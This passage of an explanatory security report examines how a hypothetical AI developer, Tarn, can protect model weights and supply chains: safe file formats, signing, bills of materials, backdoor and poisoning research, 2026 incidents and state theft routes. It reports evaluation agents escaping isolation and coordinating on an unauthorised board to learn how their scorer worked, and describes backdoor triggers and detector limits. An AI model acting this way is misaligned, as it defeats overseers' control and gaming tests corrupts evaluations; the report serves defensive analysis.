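Tarn could be confident about leaving the operator untrusted only if skilled testers had taken the role of the operator and failed. Tarn would give them a server running a decoy model whose weights are as large as the real ones but worthless. The testers would succeed if they recovered a usable part of the weights, got the key server to release the key to an unprotected machine, or changed the model's answers without setting off an alarm.

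The result would depend on how much access they had.

| What the testers get | What existing evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Full remote control of the host and its management processor | Researchers have broken the processors' protections several times, mostly in ways that updates can fix |
| The same, plus an open server and a spare one to study for weeks | The testers would probably win on the Intel and AMD processors attacked in 2025 |
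| The same, plus a laboratory and a supply of accelerators to destroy | Nobody outside the chip companies seems to know |

The testers should also be allowed to use keys from a processor they bring in from elsewhere, because that is how TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation. Tarn should then tell its own staff that one such key has leaked and time how long they take to block it. Chip makers would have to show the testers the closed software that Gu and colleagues couldn't examine.

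There is some demand for this work. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked the most important areas of AI security. They placed implementing confidential computing fourth and developing ways to audit AI companies and systems seventh. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits.

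A failed attack would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more skilled team might succeed. Tarn should therefore ask how much time, money and access the testers used, so that it can compare them with RAND's grades of attacker. Until a machine withstands the test in the second row, Tarn should count anyone who can open its servers among the people it trusts, and vet them accordingly.

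## Can a model be vouched for when it is deployed?

Attestation can show Tarn's customer what software a server is running, but not whether the model it is about to load can be trusted. A customer that installs its own copy of the weights also needs to know whether the file is safe to load, whether it is the file Tarn released, and whether the model behaves as it should. A file can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Tarn needs to know the same things about models it downloads, such as a small one it might use to filter training data.

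### Is the file safe to load?

A saved model is mostly a long list of numbers, which can't do anything by themselves. But pickle files can run hidden code because they store an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer.

Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file contains the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so the program that opens it only has to copy them into memory. An attacker could still make a malformed file that exploits any bug in that program, but this is much harder than putting a command in a pickle file.

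Tarn still faces risks even if it accepts only safetensors files. Models with an unusual architecture often come with Python code that the user has to run first, and this code can do anything a pickle file can. Converting an old file can also be risky. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, cites work by the security company HiddenLayer on hijacking a Hugging Face service that converted models to safetensors. An attacker could have used the service to put malware in models. Tarn could avoid this by converting files itself on an isolated machine.

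Scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them and flag any that look dangerous. A scanner that works from a list of dangerous functions misses any that aren't listed. One that allows only functions known to be harmless is stricter, but it also rejects some legitimate files. Scanning is still worthwhile for older models that nobody has converted, as long as Tarn then opens them on a machine with no stored passwords and no internet connection.

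Engineers have largely solved this problem for the weights themselves. If Tarn refuses every format that can run code, it can open a file without first deciding whether the author is honest.

### Is it the file that Tarn released?

A name on a public repository is weak evidence of who made a model. OWASP warns that an attacker can break into a supplier's account or create a similar one. In one of its examples, the developer of WizardLM, a popular model, withdraws it, and an attacker then publishes a fake containing malware and backdoors under the same name.

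Tarn's customer could reject most fakes if Tarn signed its model, which would work roughly like this:

1. Tarn calculates a cryptographic hash (a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge) for every file in the release, including the settings as well as the weights.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. It publishes the signature with the files. Ideally it also records the signature in a public log, so that it can notice if someone else signs a model in its name.
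4. The customer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with Tarn's public key.
5. The customer's serving software repeats the check whenever it loads the weights, and refuses files that fail.

The customer should get the public key by a separate route, because an attacker who controlled the download page could replace the key along with the model. Reading a 2-terabyte model to check it takes only about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second.

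Adoption of model signing is patchy. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA has started signing models in its own catalogue. But OWASP's 2025 guidance says that published models come with no strong assurance of their origin, and that the documentation in model repositories doesn't guarantee it. OWASP recommends signatures and file hashes to compensate.

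A signature also stops matching once anyone changes the file, even for a good reason. Users often shrink models, retrain them or merge several into one, and OWASP notes that merged models have topped a popular leaderboard. Whoever makes the new version has to sign it and record which model it came from. Small add-on files called LoRA adapters are easy to overlook. Tarn's customer could verify all 2 terabytes of the original, then attach an unsigned adapter that changes how the model behaves.

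Models inside phone apps have the same problem, because an attacker can take an app apart, replace the model and offer the altered app for download. OWASP cites one such attack that affected 116 apps on Google Play, including some for recognising cash or faces. It recommends encrypting these models, checking their integrity, and having the app shut down if the phone's firmware is unfamiliar.

### What a bill of materials adds

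A signature identifies the finished file, while an AI bill of materials lists what went into it. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording each source's exact version, origin, hash and token count, and what the developer did to it before training. It also recommends keeping a protected record of the mixture, such as 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums, because someone who changed those proportions could bias the model without adding new data.

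Tarn would put this list together in stages:

1. The data team records each source when it collects it, and again after cleaning.
2. The training team adds the code packages, settings and any earlier model it started from.
3. Tarn adds the hash of the finished weights, which ties the list to one particular file, and signs the whole list.
4. The customer checks the signature and searches the list for anything it already knows to be unsafe.

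The list is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers found a poisoned dataset next year, the customer could search its records and learn within minutes whether Tarn had used it. Without the list, the customer would have to ask Tarn and rely on somebody there remembering. OWASP recommends bills of materials for ordinary software but describes the AI versions as an emerging area that organisations should evaluate.

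### When the signature is genuine and the contents are bad

A valid signature shows only that someone with access to Tarn's key signed the file. SolarWinds' backdoored update had a genuine signature too.

Attackers exploited the same gap in June 2026 with a self-spreading program called Miasma. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, reports that they hijacked the credentials that an automated system used to publish Red Hat cloud packages. They then released more than 90 malicious versions of 32 packages, with supply chain integrity signatures attached. Developers who checked those signatures would have had no reason to reject the packages. Requiring a second person to approve each release might have stopped the attack, as might waiting a few days before installing new versions.

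Someone can read a malicious package's code afterwards and find the harmful part, but this isn't possible with weights. Signing every checkpoint makes it harder for an insider to edit one unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the training data is poisoned, because the training job itself writes the attacker's behaviour into the weights and Tarn then signs the result in good faith.

So signing can answer the question of origin, provided that developers sign and protect their keys. The question of behaviour needs other evidence.

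### How much poison is enough?

Dave Banerjee, who writes about compute policy, describes three types of behaviour that an attacker might plant in a model: a systematic ideological bias, a basic backdoor and a sophisticated secret loyalty. A defender can look for a backdoor by searching for the trigger that activates it, but an ideological bias might affect every answer and have no trigger to find.

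*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, all trained from scratch. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The experiments used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the backdoor was unreliable with 100. People had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to attack.

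The models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest used more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if they had to make up the same percentage of the training data as for the smallest model.

| Model size (weights) | Training data (tokens) | Share that was poisoned | Documents needed at a constant percentage |
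|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

If an attacker had to poison a constant percentage of the training documents, a trillion-weight model like Tarn's would require about 417,000. An attacker would struggle to get that many past Tarn's filters, but could write 250 web pages in a weekend. However, nobody has shown that 250 would be enough for a model as large as Tarn's, because the largest model tested was nearly 80 times smaller.

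The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was also very simple. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice, and an attacker would probably prefer a model that writes insecure code for one customer. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they poisoned models during fine-tuning to make them comply with harmful requests. That strengthens the evidence, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a subtle behaviour during the main training run that would survive everything Tarn does afterwards.

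Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove a backdoor planted in a model. Microsoft treats such backdoors as a separate threat from malicious code in a model file, because the model has learned a conditional instruction and the file contains nothing to execute.

A coding agent again combines the two threats. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead such agents to run malicious code. This could happen even if the weights are in a safe format, because the agent writes the command itself and has permission to run it. Tarn's customer could limit the damage by running the agent on a machine with few permissions, whether or not it trusts the model.

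### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

The most thorough attempt to detect planted behaviour was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) is its final report. Research teams submitted detection software, and testers ran it on clean and poisoned models that the teams had never seen. The models covered images, text, games and cybersecurity, and later included language models.

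The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical anomalies. It is fast and doesn't require running the model, but it is much less effective on larger models. It works best when the defender has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's outputs to find an input that makes it misbehave. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, although it needs far more computing power.

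The testers scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5.

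Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker may be happy with a weak backdoor. If a trigger works only 20% of the time and the attacker can try it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 99%

The testers also monitored language models while they ran, using a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity to recognise when a backdoor was active. Its average score was 0.935. It did better when the planted response came straight after the trigger (0.998) than when it could come anywhere later (0.865). The result suggests that backdoors leave traces inside a model. However, training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which Tarn's customer wouldn't have, so the result doesn't suggest that a buyer can find an unknown backdoor.

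False alarms were another persistent problem. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that a detector can flag as backdoors. As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 downloaded models is poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned models and 5% of the clean ones. Only about 2% of the flagged models would be poisoned. A detector would need to raise very few false alarms before Tarn could use it to screen thousands of downloads.

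Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues found methods that weaken backdoors, but none that guarantees a clean model without harming its normal performance. They call large language models an unsolved "security crisis", partly because there are too many possible inputs to search and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. TrojAI didn't cover models with more than 7 billion weights, advanced reasoning models or agents. Tarn's model is well outside the range in which anyone has tested these detectors.

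Reese and colleagues recommend independent testing before deployment, careful sourcing of data and models, filters on the running system, and continuous monitoring. These measures are sensible, but they only manage the risk, which nobody can rule out.

### Testing the version that will run

A customer can also test a model too early. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models. It activates only if the user has adapted the model to a new task with a lightweight method called prompt learning and the attacker's trigger appears in an image.

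In one test, the trigger worked on 0.10% of images before the adaptation, the same as in a clean model, and on nearly 99% afterwards. Two well-known detectors rated all six poisoned models as clean, and a third caught the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones. One repair method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use.

The attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its intended task, so the victim would have noticed. The results cover only image models and one way of adapting them.

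BadBone resembles HAMLOCK, the attack split between a model and a chip, because the inspected part looks harmless until it joins the rest of the system. Tarn's customer should therefore repeat its tests after shrinking the model, adding adapters and installing it on the machines that will run it. Testing only the file Tarn sent would miss anything those steps activate.

### Three incidents in 2026

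Three attacks in 2026 give some idea of which threats the different ways of modelling would have put on Tarn's list.

The first was the backdoored release of LiteLLM, which came through the project's build system and stole users' cloud credentials. A layered model would have included LiteLLM, but probably not its build tools. RAND's attacker-based list includes code that a developer builds into its software. An asset map that followed Tarn's access keys would have been the most useful, because a gateway like LiteLLM may hold keys for every AI provider it connects to.

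The second attack began with a flaw that was more than a year old. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report by the security company Sysdig, describes an operator that broke into a server running Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. The flaw let anyone on the internet run code there without logging in, and CISA had listed it as actively exploited in May 2025. The operator then reached a separate database server and encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a key that it never saved, so the victim couldn't have recovered them even by paying.

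Days later the same operator returned to the Langflow server with a program built to encrypt AI files. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the program targets about 180 file types, including safetensors weights and training datasets. The attacker took over the whole computer by using Langflow's permission to control other software on it. Installing the available update would have blocked the attacker's way in, and removing that permission would have contained the damage.

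Sysdig's title calls the program ransomware "built to destroy AI models", and the incident is good evidence that someone has built such a tool. The evidence that a company has lost a model is weak, because there is no public proof that the program destroyed one. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) points out that the researchers named no victim and never published the number of encrypted files. The Langflow server may even have been a decoy. Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to read and a stolen file that ended up "inside the jail", which sounds like a monitored trap, though he never calls it one.

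Clark believes an AI agent carried out both attacks. In the first, the code was full of explanations of its purpose, and the attacker fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. In the second, the attacker wrote and corrected six scripts in under five and a half minutes until one worked. This is fairly convincing evidence that a model wrote the code, but Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions, so a person may have chosen the targets.

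A layered threat model covers this attack well. Tarn's table had an entry for an intruder who deletes the saved weights. RAND's list concerns theft, so it would have covered the break-in but not the goal, since the program had no way to send files out. Clark estimates that rebuilding a typical company's customised model would cost $75,000 to $500,000, and writes that encrypted models often can't be restored, but that is true only if there is no backup. Tarn's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so one encrypted copy kept offline, with its key stored elsewhere, would save Tarn from repeating the training run.

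The third incident involved Hugging Face, the repository from which much of the industry downloads its models. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, broke into it during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. It also reported that about 700 had joined the attack, which it concluded seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

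An attacker-based threat model would probably have missed this attack, because RAND's grades describe people and what they can spend, and nobody had ordered it. A team using a layered threat model would have listed the repository as a supplier, but without this attacker in mind. Intel's asset-centred method comes closest to catching the attack because it treats the criteria for checking a model as an asset, so a team following it would at least have asked who might want to get at the scorer.

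The agents' apparent motive didn't require altering anyone's model, but an intruder with a different motive might have tried. Hashes displayed on the repository would offer little protection, since someone who could replace a model might also be able to replace its hash. A signature made with a key that the developer keeps somewhere else would expose the change. Tarn should never store its signing key with the company that distributes its models, and its customers should check the signature again after any break-in there.

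## Which routes do state intelligence services take?

Tarn could suffer any of those three attacks even if no government were interested in it. If an intelligence service did want its model, Tarn would have to guess how the service would try to get it, and specialists disagree on that.

Some expect states to tamper with what Tarn buys, because states have the money, patience and access that a hidden implant requires. Lee, for example, warns of backdoors in Chinese-made data centre equipment. Others expect a state to use the cheapest route, usually recruiting an employee, stealing a password or distilling the model through its public interface.

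An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, argues that intelligence services could take the routes that need fewer resources. It describes three breaches that exposed the security clearance files of more than 20 million US federal employees, the health records of nearly 80 million people and the financial histories of about 145 million. A foreign service could combine these records to find out who holds a clearance and who is in debt. Recruiting someone this way is plausible, but the article comes from people building a secure communications product and doesn't show that anyone has used the records to recruit somebody at an AI company.

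The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a state steals a password from Tarn's repair company and uses it to reach the weights, it has carried out a supply chain attack that takes little effort. Their real disagreement is about implants, and so about whether Tarn should worry about altered equipment before passwords and staff.

### States have used suppliers for decades

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, drawing on an internal CIA history. More than 120 countries bought the company's machines, and the two agencies had weakened many of them so that they could read the messages. The BND gave up its share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

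The agencies needed money, a neutral country's reputation and a few managers who could keep the secret. Most of the staff didn't know, and some engineers noticed the weaknesses and tried to fix them. Customers could have protected themselves by designing their own ciphers. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western links and never bought its machines, so the operation missed two of the governments whose messages its owners most wanted to read.

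Intelligence services can also tamper with equipment in transit, which doesn't require buying a company. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, describe how NSA staff diverted routers and servers on their way to chosen customers, installed implants, repacked the boxes and sent them on. According to a 2010 document, one implant made contact only after several months. The NSA needed the parcel to pass through a place it could reach, and a target important enough to justify opening boxes by hand. The implants gave it access to networks that were hard to break into from outside. Customers could have checked for tampering by comparing the equipment with the manufacturer's records when it arrived. Cisco, whose equipment appears in the documents, later shipped some orders to addresses unconnected with the customer.

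Russia's intelligence service was also patient at SolarWinds, taking about 13 months from entering the network to planting the backdoor. A later attack on the US Treasury was simpler. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the department said in December 2024 that a state-linked hacker had used a stolen key to reach some of its unclassified data. Investigators connected the attack with a compromised key at BeyondTrust, a supplier of remote support software. Restricting that key's access would have limited the damage. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* announces sanctions on the hacker and on a company linked to a Chinese group known for breaking into American telephone networks.

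| Operation | State | What it needed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | United States and West Germany | Ownership of the supplier | Journalists obtained a CIA history |
| Intercepted shipments | United States | The parcel, for a short time | A contractor leaked documents |
| SolarWinds | Russia | A long stay in the supplier's network | FireEye investigated a break-in at its own company |
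| US Treasury | China | A supplier's stolen key | The supplier warned its customer |

Crypto AG and the intercepted shipments both involved altered equipment, and both became public because someone leaked documents. No customer had proved the tampering by inspecting the equipment. Companies discovered the SolarWinds and Treasury attacks within two years of the first intrusion. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is consistent with the difficulty of checking chips.

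A patient state may not need implants. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept its access to some American infrastructure companies for at least five years. The group relied heavily on stolen passwords and the victims' own administrative tools.

### The engineer who took Google's designs

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI technology without going through a supplier. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The files covered the design of Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking component and the software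 that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The published descriptions don't mention model weights.

While Ding was copying these files, a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer. The Cipher Brief reported a salary of about $14,800 a month, plus bonuses and stock. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he promoted Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

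Google detected unauthorised uploads only in December 2023, seven months after the last upload listed in the indictment. A prompt alert about confidential files going to a personal account would have stopped the theft sooner. Comparing badge records with Ding's login locations might have exposed the badge trick.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts and let the trade secret counts stand.

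On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

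The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria ruled that the evidence was insufficient for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Some of the most suggestive evidence came later. The Zhisuan document dates from November 2023, and Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme around the same time. The ruling does not settle whether the government had any part in the theft, because Chhabria was deciding only what a jury could conclude about Ding's knowledge and intentions.

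MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has sanctioned his business network. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that five entities were sanctioned. Sanctions don't have to meet a criminal court's standard of proof, so they add little to what the trial established. The case is strong evidence that one employee can take much of the know-how behind an AI supercomputer, but weak evidence about what Chinese intelligence does.

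### Copying through the customer's entrance

A distiller doesn't have to recruit anyone, because Tarn sells access to its answers. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies used a grey market of resellers to get around regional bans, shared premium subscriptions between teams, and switched routes when a provider blocked them.

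Buying a model's answers to train another model can be cheap. If Tarn charged $20 per million tokens (an invented price), 5 billion tokens of its answers would cost $100,000. The buyer would still need its own accelerators, engineers and partly trained model.

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them. An intelligence service could buy the same access, but it would have little reason to if companies were already doing the work.

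Part of the warning is hard to reconcile with public release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The rest of the accusation could still be correct, but this discrepancy is a reason not to treat every entry in the lists as established.

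The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that in February Anthropic publicly blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these firms, but it can also see the accounts, which outsiders can't.

The most disputed claim is that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, made the claim in July. ASCII's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* reports doubts about the timing, because by its dates Fable had been public for only 15 days when Moonshot released a preview of K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

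Some circumstantial evidence came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how Moonshot got the text, since plenty of such text is on the public web. The September warning repeated the claim about Fable.

By 10 September the accused firms had not publicly answered the details of the accusations. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, according to its report *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) knew of no rebuttal from any of the companies.

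China's foreign ministry responded by attributing the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, but Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that it also defended distillation as a common practice and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. That defence is closer to excusing distillation as widespread than to denying it. The ministry has a point about double standards, since Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. But this doesn't settle whether the six firms used fake accounts or broke the providers' terms.

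Tarn can look for distillers among its customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. The agencies suggest strengthening identity checks, varying the answers, and quietly moving suspects to a weaker model. An honest company with automated overnight jobs might show some of the same signs, so Tarn could end up secretly giving a legitimate customer worse answers.

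### What can be learned from silence?

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. Ding took designs and documents, and the agencies accused the six companies of copying models through their answers. The cases don't establish whether states have stolen weights without being detected or haven't stolen any.

Suppose states have stolen weights either five times or never, and each theft has an independent chance *d* of becoming public. If no theft has become public, the odds change as follows:

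odds of five thefts afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − d)^5

| Belief in five thefts beforehand | Belief afterwards if *d* is 10% | Belief afterwards if *d* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 22% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Silence always lowers the figure, so it can't be evidence that thefts have happened. How far it lowers the figure depends on *d*, which nobody outside the intelligence services knows. Security experts told RAND that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret, which suggests that *d* is small. If so, silence barely changes the figure and can't be used to estimate how many thefts there have been.

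Counts of known cases can't settle the dispute over which route states use most, because some routes are easier to detect than others. Suppose states recruited 10 employees and planted 50 implants, and investigators found 40% of the recruits but only 2% of the implants. The public would hear of four recruits and one implant, and would probably conclude that states prefer to recruit people, even though they had planted five times as many implants. Detectability also differs between other routes, since distillation leaves records with the provider, while a good hardware implant may leave nothing that a customer would notice.

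Cost is a better guide, and trying a stolen password costs much less than trying an altered chip. Hacking is also getting cheaper. The Cipher Brief describes a September 2025 campaign in which hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology firms. Anthropic confidently judged that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The tool did 80 to 90% of the work. The cost of getting an altered circuit through a foundry has not fallen by a comparable amount.

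This argument is also weaker for a state that already has an implant programme, as the NSA had for shipped equipment, because one more implant may take little extra effort.

### It depends on what the state wants

A state that wants to copy the weights needs to succeed only once, and being discovered a year later may hardly matter because Tarn can't take the weights back. This favours stolen credentials and recruited staff, which the state can use as soon as the model is finished. The state also needs accelerators to run the stolen model, but export controls may not stop it from getting them. The Cipher Brief reports that a Houston businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA GPUs.

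Altered products are better suited to sabotage, which requires a change that stays hidden until it takes effect. Israel hid explosives in pagers that the armed group Hezbollah bought, and thousands of them exploded in Lebanon in September 2024. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation. Israel needed to control a seller that Hezbollah trusted, so Hezbollah's best defence would probably have been to check who controlled that seller. A saboteur targeting Tarn would more likely poison its training data or alter its software, because neither requires a factory.

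If the state wants access it can use later, it has to keep that access hidden for years while Tarn changes its passwords, replaces machines and loses staff. Firmware and update systems are attractive targets because a compromise there survives most of those changes. A recruited employee might last as long, but could also resign or confess.

A state may also want to stop Tarn from running its model at all, which doesn't require secrecy. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that on 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, and the region suffered outages. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and NVIDIA among possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but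 did not carry out the strike.

Iran needed the locations of some very large data centres and weapons with enough range to hit them. Encryption and background checks would have made no difference. Air defences might help, but a cloud customer's best protection is spare capacity in another region.

Tarn could restore its weights from a backup, but it might wait months for new accelerators. An attacker could get a similar result without missiles by interfering with a site's power or cooling controls. Tarn might then struggle to prove who did it.

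### When a state can order a supplier to help

RAND mostly considered foreign states, but a government also has power over companies on its own territory. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to compel communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Congress widened the definition of a provider in 2024, and critics said the new wording could cover data centre operators. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets ministers secretly order communications companies to keep the ability to hand over data.

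These laws differ in their limits and in how far courts can check their use. The American and British ones were written for communications, and it isn't clear that either government could use them to obtain a company's model weights. The wording of a law is also a poor guide to how much help a government gets, because a government that owns a supplier, or buys its products in large quantities, may get help without issuing an order.

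A state that compels a supplier to cooperate gets access it would otherwise have to obtain by hacking or bribery. An operator's staff already have badges and a reason to open the servers, so nobody needs to break in. But managers and lawyers at the supplier may learn of the request, and one of them might disclose it. The supplier also has a strong interest in resisting, since customers elsewhere would leave if they found out.

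Tarn therefore needs to know which governments can give orders to each supplier, as well as what the supplier can reach. The location of a supplier's head office can be misleading, since a repair company with a Dutch parent might send engineers from three countries and keep its remote support system in a fourth. An order to the freight company could give a state roughly the access the NSA had when it opened parcels, while an order to the data centre operator could give it access to machines that already contain the weights. Confidential computing makes the operator's software access less useful, but an operator who can open the servers may still be able to defeat it.

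### Two orders for Tarn

The most likely routes depend on the attacker. The table covers two: a foreign service that wants Tarn's abilities within a year and has no power over any of Tarn's suppliers, and a patient attacker that wants access for a decade and can give orders to Tarn's data centre operator. The order of the routes is a judgement based on their costs and what each delivers, because the public cases don't show how often each is used.

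| Place | Foreign state in a hurry | Patient state with power over the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distillation | Orders to the operator |
| 2 | Stolen credentials, from Tarn or a supplier | Altered firmware or software updates |
| 3 | Recruited staff | Recruited staff |
| 4 | Altered software packages or updates | Stolen credentials |
| 5 | Hardware altered before delivery | Hardware altered before delivery |
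| 6 | – | Distillation |

Distillation ranks first for the state in a hurry because it is cheap, can start at once and produces something even if every other attempt fails. If that state needs the weights themselves, distillation is ruled out and stolen credentials rank first. The middle rankings in each column are the least certain, and one well-placed engineer could be more useful than any number of stolen passwords.

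Altered hardware also ranks low for the patient state, even though this is the attacker best able to use it. A state that can compel the operator to cooperate can have a part changed after delivery, when it knows which machines hold the weights, so it doesn't have to plan around a foundry. If the state had power over the packaging factory instead, altered hardware and copied identity keys would rank near the top. People who expect implants are therefore most likely to be right about a state that controls a factory but can't get into the data centre.

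Several kinds of evidence would change the order:

- An independent laboratory could publish its examination of an altered accelerator or server board from a working data centre. One good case would raise hardware in both columns, because it would show that a state had thought the effort worthwhile.
- Court evidence that an intelligence service had recruited someone at an AI developer, which the Ding trial did not provide, would move staff above stolen credentials.
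- Tests might show that altered answers make distillation much less useful. Distillation would then fall, although it would remain a cheap thing to try.
- Companies could report how intruders first got in, including break-ins that failed. If suppliers' keys appeared much more often than employees' own passwords, Tarn should treat them as separate routes and put the suppliers' keys higher.
- A court ruling or a leaked order could show whether a government can use its surveillance laws to reach model weights. A clear refusal by a court would lower compulsion in that country, at least for a state that obeys its courts.

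## Can a chain be made to withstand a state?

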